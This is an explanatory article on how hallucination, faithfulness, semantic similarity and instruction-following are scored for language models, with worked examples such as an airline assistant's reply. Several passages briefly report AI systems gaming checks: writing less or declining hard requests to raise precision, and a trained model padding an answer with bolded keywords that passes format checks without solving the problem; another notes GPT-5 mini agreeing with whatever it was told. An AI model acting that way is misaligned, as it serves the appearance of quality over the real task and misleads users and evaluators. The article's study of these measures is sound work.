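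Even with web search, the evidence seldom contradicts a claim marked "unsupported". For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people check 320 claims, which GPT-4 had extracted from model answers, against search results for each claim. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted 9. They were inconclusive for the other 135, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim or connected its parts. Song and colleagues counted both the contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so the evidence contradicted only 6% of the claims in that category. If a tester calls the whole category "hallucinations", the hallucination rate mostly counts claims that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

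### Why precision alone favours short answers

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so it ignores what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. A model could also raise its score by writing only one safe sentence or by declining every difficult request.

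Longer answers contain a larger share of errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were accurate, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, they put a wrong birth date into the first sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as without the planted error (91.2% against 90.8%). The better explanation is that the model gives the facts it knows best first and then has to use less certain ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's precision by making it write less, without improving its knowledge.

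SAFE came with a score that penalises this, F1@K. The tester picks a number $K$ of correct claims that a complete answer should contain. If an answer makes $n$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. With $K=40$, an answer with 5 correct claims out of 5 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125, so it scores only 0.22. An answer with 36 correct claims out of 40 scores 0.90, although it contains four errors and the short answer contains none.

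This score has a guessing threshold too. As long as $S$ is no more than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}$$

As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The answer with 5 correct claims would gain from any addition with more than an 11% chance of being supported, and the one with 36 from any addition with more than a 45% chance. The incentive to add doubtful claims disappears only once the answer has $K$ supported claims.

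The choice of $K$ can change a score as much as the errors do. An answer with 20 correct claims out of 20 scores 1.00 if $K$ is 20 and 0.67 if $K$ is 40. Song and colleagues set $K$ separately for each type of task, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. This is sensible because a good answer about a medical condition needs more facts than a good answer about a date. But adding models that give longer answers to the comparison can raise $K$ and lower another model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the same score with GPT-5 as the grader, describes $K$ as the median number of supported claims. If many claims are unsupported, this definition gives a lower $K$ and a higher score for the same answer.

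### What counts as one claim

The denominator also depends on how the text is split into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The first is trivial, and the last two are nearly the same opinion. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number". Such trivial claims make an answer look more accurate because they are almost never wrong, while opinions and figures of speech make it look less accurate because no source can support them.

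VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that can be checked. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The extracting model is also given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts each claim. Human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in short stories, which suggests that it ignores fiction.

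However, if the details are kept together in one claim, a single wrong detail makes the whole claim wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, not counting its overseas departments. Suppose a model gets everything right except the year. VeriScore treats the sentence as one wrong claim and scores it 0 out of 1. TriQua splits it into a core statement (France has 64.5 million people) and two qualifiers (the year, and the exclusion of the overseas departments). Only the year is wrong, so the score is 2 out of 3, or 0.67.

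Neither score is obviously right, because the error matters little to someone who wants a rough idea of France's size but gives someone plotting population over time a wrong data point.

Splitting the sentence into separate claims would give partial credit too, but a grader would have to check "France has a population of 64.5 million" without the qualifiers. A source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher number, so the grader might reject a correct figure. TriQua avoids this by showing the judge model the whole statement and asking which part is wrong. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze) describes the underlying conflict between splitting text to isolate a fact and adding information back so that the fact can be understood alone.

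Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 biographies with human labels. Its scores differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. The gain is modest, and the comparison may favour TriQua because the human scores were also shares of very small claims. Splitting did not help when the task was to verify short claims with the evidence already attached. With the larger of two Qwen models as the grader, checking the whole claim gave an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. With the smaller model, checking the whole claim led by four points. A true claim is rejected if the grader misjudges any one of its parts, so splitting it into more parts creates more chances for error.

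CREDENCE checks how a model has split a sentence into claims. A program looks for claims that still contain two statements, for names or numbers that have disappeared, and for near-duplicates. It repairs what it can and may ask the model to try once more. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of sentences that passed all three checks rose from 45% to 88%. The check for missing names can overlook unclear pronouns. In the Einstein example, the sentence passes because his name appears in the first claim, even though the second claim begins with "He". Tran and colleagues need a separate check on each claim to catch this. They also found that forced repairs could break up claims that a stronger model had already split well, so CREDENCE doesn't change output that passes the checks the first time.

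### Which claims matter

All of these methods follow FActScore in weighting every claim equally. If someone asks how many planets are in the solar system and gets a long answer that says "nine" and then describes the planets correctly, the one error that matters is a small fraction of the claims.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little the usual scores change when an answer's most important piece of information is removed or falsified. They used GPT-4o to make each change separately in answers to 6,733 questions. Their alternative, VITAL, uses a judge model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported. A stricter version flags the whole answer if any vital claim is unsupported.

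On questions with a single answer, the results were:

| Score | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered FActScore by only 6 points, but VITAL precision by 24. Neither score detected when the key fact was missing, because precision covers only the claims an answer makes. To detect omissions, Wanner and colleagues use a recall score. A model lists the vital facts from the source documents that an answer should contain, and the score is the share of them that the answer covers. Removing the key fact lowered this score from 52.4% to 27.5%.

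The strict version caught nine in ten of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals probably contained errors, since nobody had verified them, but a developer could not use this flag alone to decide which answers to block. VITAL also works less well for open requests such as "tell me about George Washington", where it is unclear which facts are vital. Falsifying one lowered VITAL precision by only 7 points. The importance labels also come from a language model, and Wanner and colleagues do not settle how much more a vital claim should count, because that would depend on what users care about.

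### Summaries and answers from supplied documents

When a system answers from documents it was given, the tester already has the evidence and can measure faithfulness without searching for it. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing such systems, uses the FActScore formula with the retrieved passages as the source $C$. A judge model splits the answer into statements and checks whether each one follows from the passages. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that do.

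Vectara's leaderboard, which Tamber and colleagues date to 2023, uses a classifier called HHEM to score each summary as a whole rather than splitting it into claims. The resulting hallucination rate therefore depends on summary length. Suppose 1 claim in 200 is unsupported, errors occur independently, and the classifier catches them all. About 5% of ten-claim summaries would then contain a hallucination, compared with 14% of thirty-claim summaries. A model that writes shorter summaries can look more faithful without making fewer errors per claim.

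Stanford HAI's range of 1.8% to 5.4% comes from this leaderboard. It can't be compared with the leaderboard's early figures, because Vectara has replaced the original articles with a harder and more varied set. The best models' scores on the old set had become too close to distinguish them well.

Google's FACTS Grounding applies a stricter rule to longer answers. The model gets a document and a request, and judge models check whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim in the answer. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or if it evades the request, even if nothing in it is wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the results from December 2025, when Google published FACTS Grounding as part of a larger set of tests. Another test in the set has the model answer short factual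 questions without search or documents.

| Model | Answers based on a document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |

The three models' scores differ by at most 8 points on faithfulness to a document but by up to 46 points on recall from memory. Someone choosing a model to answer from a company's own documents would learn little from the recall scores.

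The airline assistant's reply can be scored in the same way, with the results of its tool calls as the source. Only the €40 fee lacks support, so its faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.80. The other rules give different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Share of sentences supported or not applicable | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| Share of vital claims supported | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
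| Whole reply must be supported | Fails | 0 |

Google's ADK uses the second rule, which gives a higher score because it counts the three sentences of pleasantries, labelled "not applicable", as passes. The third assumes that a judge would label the two things the customer asked for, the move and the fee, as vital.

Under the first rule, the invented fee counts no more than a wrong seat number would. Adding three correct details from the booking, such as the terminal, would also have raised the reply's score to 7/8, or 0.88, without correcting the fee.

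### Checking citations over a whole conversation

In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, PerplexityAI cited sources about as often for unsupported sentences (37.6%) as for supported ones (36.0%), although citations make an answer look easier to trust. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

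The grader then checks whether each claim's cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether the source's content supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, which SimpleQA excludes. SAFE could miss such an error because it reads only the short snippets that Google returns. The HalluHard grader opens the source, including PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds until it has enough evidence.

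The best result was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. The two right-hand columns cover only the questions about research papers.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Source wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

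Search nearly eliminated made-up references, but not claims that went beyond what the reference said. On the research questions, checking only that the sources exist would have put both models' error rates with search at about 7%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the grader could open PDFs of the papers and the tested models often could not. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate rose from 33.5% without search to 35.6% with it.

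On the questions that required citations, the rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Repeating a wrong reference is different from making new errors because of it, so this finding is compatible with the experiment on biographies, where an early error did little damage. The rates may also have risen because the follow-up questions asked for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up requests were narrower.

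These averages combine a rate per claim for each of the three fields with citations and a rate per answer for programming, where Fan and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function call. To limit costs, they used 100 conversations from each field with citations, grading up to five claims per answer, and all 200 programming conversations, so each model's result is based on about 500 conversations. The grader agreed with two human annotators on 97% of verdicts about sources and 88% of verdicts about content, but this check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers.

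Taking the same number of claims from each answer only partly prevents models from gaining by saying less, although Fan and colleagues argue that it does prevent this. A model that makes five safe claims still gets a better rate than one that makes five safe claims and ten risky ones. The grader also extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it doesn't count doubtful statements without one.

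GPT-5 family models had hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, even without a search tool. GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, also without search. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, and a claim can be supported by any source on the web. HalluHard's questions cover obscure details, and a claim must be supported by the source the model cited, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination there but not on LongFact.

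## How is a change in meaning measured?

Checking an answer claim by claim takes many searches or judge-model calls. Comparing the whole answer with another text takes less work, and many testing tools turn the comparison into one number. That number is meant to measure semantic deviation, the difference in meaning between the two texts.

How to interpret a difference in meaning depends on what the output is compared with. If it is compared with a reference answer, a large difference suggests that the output is wrong. If it is compared with the system's own earlier output, the difference measures drift, such as a change in behaviour after an update. Comparing several answers to the same question measures consistency. Neither drift nor consistency shows which answer is right, because the system may have improved since the earlier output or may be repeating the same mistake.

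### Four ways to compare two texts

The simplest measure counts shared words. ROUGE is a family of such scores, and ROUGE-1 counts single words, as UK AISI's F1 for short answers does. If the reference has $r$ words, the output has $o$ words and they share $m$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r+o}$$

The table applies the F1 formula to sentences from three studies of similarity scores: *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025).

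| Reference | Output | Same meaning? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snake bites the tiger | A tiger is being bitten by a serpent | Yes | 0.15 |
| The snake bites the tiger | The tiger bites the snake | No | 1.00 |
| Investor Alice owns a 20% stake | Investor Alice owns a 5% stake | No | 0.83 |
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity | No | 0.93 |

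The only faithful rewording gets by far the lowest score. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, partly accounts for word order, but it still gives the swapped sentence 0.75 and the faithful one 0.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with graded ones, so that "serpent" can match "snake". To do this it uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and training makes the lists similar for texts that are similar in meaning or use. BERTScore computes one embedding for each word (strictly, for each word or piece of a word), taking the surrounding words into account. It then pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text. For reference words $x_i$ and output words $y_j$, recall and precision are

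$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i \max_j \text{sim}(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{o}\sum_j \max_i \text{sim}(x_i, y_j)$$

and the final score is usually their harmonic mean. This helps with synonyms, but "20%" and "5%" are also similar words in identical surroundings, so they make a good match too.

A sentence embedding model computes a single embedding for the whole text. The usual way to compare two of these, $u$ and $v$, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

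$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In most tools, "semantic similarity" means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. To get the cosine, the lists are multiplied position by position, and the sum of the results is divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

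Testers can also measure a change in meaning by checking for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts in order and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary because "a penguin is swimming" entails "a bird is swimming", but not the other way round. If only one direction holds, the tester learns that one text contains a detail the other lacks. A cosine similarity of 0.9 can't show what kind of difference there is.

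Li and colleagues used an entailment model to check sentences that a program had altered, and kept only the pairs that the model labelled contradictory with more than 90% confidence. Two people then read 200 of these pairs, and each found a real difference in meaning in at least 98% of them. This suggests that the pairs that passed are sound, but it is a limited test of the entailment model, because almost all the alterations would have changed the meaning anyway. It also does not show how often the model would reject a faithful rewording.

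A judge model can also make the comparison. ADK has a criterion that uses one to check whether a reply is equivalent to the reference. The reply may add correct details, so this check is closer to one-way entailment.

### What embeddings miss

Cao compared the negated polar-bear sentence with a headline that people had rated as almost equivalent to the original, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the headline was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the negation 0.94 and the headline 0.82, so any threshold low enough to pass the headline would also pass the negation.

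This example is worse than average. Cao also tested many sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. The models scored the paraphrase above the negation in 77% of cases when the pair was rated above 0.8, but only about half the time when it was rated between 0.6 and 0.8. Cao attributes this to the models giving more weight to topic and sentence structure than to negation. That suits a search engine, which should find documents on the same subject, but not a tester who needs to know whether two answers agree. Cao proposes giving more weight to the positions in the embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases, and using the original weights for other tasks.

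Adding "not" lowers cosine similarity even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a sentence of about 45 words which says that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. The versions with and without "not" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, while two affirmative sentences that differed by two words scored 0.96.

Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. Deng and colleagues gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers, one with a 20% stake and one with a 5% stake. The models should have placed the question closer to the 20% answer. They did so 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended on how the number was written, ranging from 62% for numbers such as 0.8 down to chance for four-digit integers.

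That task is demanding because the model has to compare each stake with 15%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) used a simpler test. It checked whether 24 models place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and did the same for weights, volumes and times. The models ranked 68% of the pairs correctly on average, and the best model reached 75%. The errors often reflected how the numbers were written. In two widely used models, 2.5 metres was closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

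Opitz and Michail tested whether embeddings contain the right information but cosine similarity fails to capture it. They trained a simple regression to predict physical distance from the differences between embeddings. The average rank agreement with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect, so changing the formula for comparing embeddings would do little to improve how changes in numbers are scored.

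Li and colleagues compared several kinds of change across 29 embedding models. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase, and an altered sentence with a different meaning. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

| Change to the sentence | Altered sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
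| Roles swapped, as with the snake and the tiger | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more than 275 languages and found a different order of difficulty. The models had to match a sentence in another language to its English original rather than to an altered English version. Negation was the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, opposites and more general words were harder. The two studies used different sentences and models, and *ALEE* compared translations instead of paraphrases, so neither order is likely to hold everywhere. In both studies, good embedding models missed some changes of every kind.

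Scores also depend on how heavily a text is reworded. Li and colleagues used one collection of paraphrases that share most of their words and another, written by ChatGPT, that share far fewer. Almost every model did well on the first, but scores fell sharply on the second. The combined score of LaBSE, a model designed to match translations, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. A faithful answer in unfamiliar words can therefore be scored as further from the reference than a wrong answer that reuses the reference's words, much as happens with ROUGE.

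### When the cosine itself is arbitrary

The failures described so far come from what embedding models learn. Steck and colleagues (2024) identified a separate, mathematical problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* In some models, training determines the dot products of the embeddings (the numerator in the cosine formula) but not their cosines.

For example, suppose a recommendation system predicts how much a customer will like a film from the dot product of their embeddings. The customer is (3, 2), and the films are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the predictions are 5 and 1. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every customer by 3, the customer becomes (1, 2) and the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films has risen from 0 to 0.8. If training only rewards good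 predictions, it doesn't favour either version, and neither cosine is the true one.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this problem is real but limited to models trained on one measure and compared with another. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, the rescaling is no longer possible, and the cosine is well defined. It then gives the same ranking as ordinary straight-line distance, because

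$$1 - \cos(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v \rVert^2$$

The reply is convincing on the point it addresses, and a tester should check how an embedding model was trained before using its cosines. But a well-defined cosine can still mostly measure topic, and normalising the embeddings doesn't add the information about numbers that they lack.

### Choosing a pass mark

Testing tools often set a threshold that a similarity score must reach to pass, but the same threshold can mean different things for different metrics. The examples in ADK's documentation use 0.8 for both word overlap and the judge model's comparison. For word overlap, 0.8 is how much of the text must match. The judge model marks each reply as valid or invalid, so 0.8 is the share of replies that must be valid.

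The range of cosine similarities also varies between models. For sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the models in Cao's test gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models gave between 0.6 and 1. With E5, a threshold of 0.8 would accept some pairs with almost nothing in common. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. Testers can also set the threshold using labelled pairs from their own task, which should include some that differ only in an important fact. If the scores for good and bad pairs overlap, no threshold will separate them. Testers need to set the threshold again whenever they change the embedding model.

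Text length can distort comparisons over time. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) points to evidence that the embeddings of longer texts lie closer together. If an update makes an assistant's replies longer, their average similarity may rise even though their meanings are no more alike. This affects any drift score built on embeddings, including the Agent Stability Index, which combines embedding similarity with other measures.

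### The flight-change reply

Suppose the airline's staff have written a reference for the assistant's reply. It has the same sentences about the flight, seat, fee and booking reference, but omits the pleasantries and gives the correct fee of €65. An embedding model might give the reply a cosine similarity of, say, 0.93 to this reference. A high score would not be surprising, because both texts are about the same airline, flight and booking, and the fee is one word out of 81. Michail and colleagues found that even a change to a whole sentence is harder to detect in a paragraph than on its own.

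Correcting the fee would probably change the 0.93 score very little, because the assistant's reply already contains 27 of the reference's 28 words. This word overlap can be counted without any assumptions about an embedding model.

| Reply | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|
| With pleasantries, fee of €40 | 0.50 |
| With pleasantries, fee of €65 | 0.51 |
| Without pleasantries, fee of €40 | 0.96 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the polite reply fails even when its fee is right, and the short reply passes with the wrong fee. Using recall would not solve the problem, because the assistant's original reply has a recall of 27/28, which is also 0.96.

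An entailment model could do better if it compared the sentences one at a time, because "the fee is €40" contradicts "the fee is €65". But for a fee, a program that compares the two numbers is simpler and more reliable. Similarity is also the wrong standard for a price, since "€64" would still misinform a customer who owes €65.

### Semantic entropy

A tester may not have a reference answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measure how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. The idea is that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one next time.

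Suppose a tester asks the airline assistant for the fee ten times, without letting it look the fee up. Seven answers say €40 in various wordings, two say €50 and one says €55. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample the answers, with enough randomness that they can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment model has to see the question as well, because "€40" and "the change costs forty euros" mean the same only as answers to a question about the fee.
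3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups.

If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

For groups of 7, 2 and 1 this gives

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same answers give 1.16 bits. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 nats if all ten differ in meaning. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings would also give 2.30 nats, even though seven of them mean the same thing.

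The score depends on the number of groups as well as on the size of the largest. Two groups of 5 give 0.69 nats, which is lower than 0.80, even though the model's most common answer appears only half the time. The score also depends on the entailment model. If three of the seven €40 answers added a detail, such as when the fee is due, the other four would no longer entail them. The groups would then have 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers, and the entropy would rise to 1.28 even though the fees in the answers stayed the same.

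A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect a mistake that the model always makes. The entropy is 0 whether the assistant says €40 every time or €65 every time. Farquhar acknowledged this in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), and added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". In a later survey, Alansari and Luqman make the same criticism of uncertainty-based methods in general, and add that these methods are very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Low entropy is evidence that a model's answer is stable, but the tester needs other evidence that the answer is true.

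A model that always answered "true" would be perfectly consistent but would get every false statement wrong. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a Washington State University experiment in which researchers took 719 hypotheses from business papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was 86.8% consistent but got all ten answers right for only 72.9% of the hypotheses. It recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, because it tended to agree with whatever statement it was given.

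Successors to semantic entropy mainly address its other weaknesses. Kernel language entropy replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, so two answers that differ by a minor detail no longer count as completely different. Semantic entropy probes reduce the computation needed by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activity, without sampling ten answers each time. Neither method can distinguish a wrong answer that the model gives consistently from a correct one.

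A tester who knows the right answers can measure consistency and correctness together. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam does this by counting how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%, for a model from another company. Requiring a right answer every time is a strict standard, because a model that gets a question right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

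### Answers that change from day to day

Ten samples taken within a minute do not show whether a chatbot will give the same answer next week. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in 2026 by putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. People, rather than a similarity score, were used to judge the answers on five criteria. One was consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gave "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways.

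Many answers were accurate, and Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Two such answers may differ by a single digit, so an embedding model could easily rate them as almost identical, although a human reader looking for a material difference would see at once that they disagree.

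Other mistakes were stable or came from old information. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A drift score comparing September's answers with those from before the change would have penalised the chatbots that correctly switched to Burnham, but not DeepSeek. For questions like this, the tester has to update the reference answer when the facts change and compare each new answer with it.

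## How is adherence to a prompt scored?

When there is no reference answer, a reply can be scored against the instruction instead. If the airline's assistant has to write under 60 words, a program can count them, but deciding whether a reply sounds friendly takes judgement. Tests of prompt adherence began with instructions that a program can check.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test. It covers 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword, no commas, a reply in JSON (a data format) or a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these instructions. In one, the model must say in under 487 words who built the first artificial ice rink.

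Even a simple check can reject a reply that follows the instruction. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. The formatting adds asterisks, so an exact comparison fails. IFEval therefore has a strict check, which uses the reply as it is, and a loose check, which tries eight versions of it. These are the original and the versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose check counts an instruction as followed if any version follows it. Removing the first line prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure.

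The loose check can also pass replies that it shouldn't. Suppose the airline assistant had put everything after the fee on a separate line. Deleting that line leaves 34 of the 81 words, so the reply passes the 60-word limit. It also passes the instruction to end with the booking reference, because the full reply ends with it. The loose score would be 4 out of 4, although no single version follows all four instructions. The full reply is too long, deleting the last line removes the booking reference, and deleting the first line removes the fee. Zhou and colleagues warn of such false passes and use the loose score only alongside the strict one.

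IFEval also reports accuracy in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. On the strict check, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt in 2023, and Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, and that the models had not learned to follow precise instructions in general. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as writing every tenth word in French or using two statements for every question. They attached these to 300 requests from real chatbot users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7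 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new instructions to be hard, so the drop alone does not prove overfitting. But they showed that training on a wider range of instruction types helps. When they trained a small model on IFEval's types plus 29 others that appear in neither test, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

Their training runs also produced an example of what these checks miss. One prompt was a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, with instructions to include certain keywords, highlight at least six sections and write at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold throughout its answer and didn't solve the problem. A program that checks only for keywords and highlighting would pass that answer.

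IFBench scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026 Ai2, the research institute that developed the test, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54% and 59% for three Claude models. It said IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index because of saturation.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, since the May scores of leading models were almost 30 points apart. One possible explanation is that the top score had stopped rising. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a later leaderboard, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, only 0.4 points above the best score in May. The models also ranked differently than on the overall index, where Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top. Following odd formatting rules exactly seems to be a fairly separate skill, and the overall index no longer reflects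 it because the test was removed.

### Turning a request into yes/no questions

Adherence to most requests can't be checked by counting words. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits such requests into yes-or-no questions for a grader. For example, one request is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether every review is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment.

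Write $m_i$ for the number of questions about request $i$, and let $r_{i,j}$ be 1 if the answer to question $j$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The score, which Qin and colleagues call the decomposed requirements following ratio, is

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

This score pools the questions from all requests, so requests with more questions count for more. Suppose a model passes 2 of 2 questions on one request and 4 of 8 on another. The pooled score is 6/10, or 0.60, while the average of the two requests' scores, 1.00 and 0.50, is 0.75. In InFoBench, the harder half of the requests contains 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it carries 69% of the weight.

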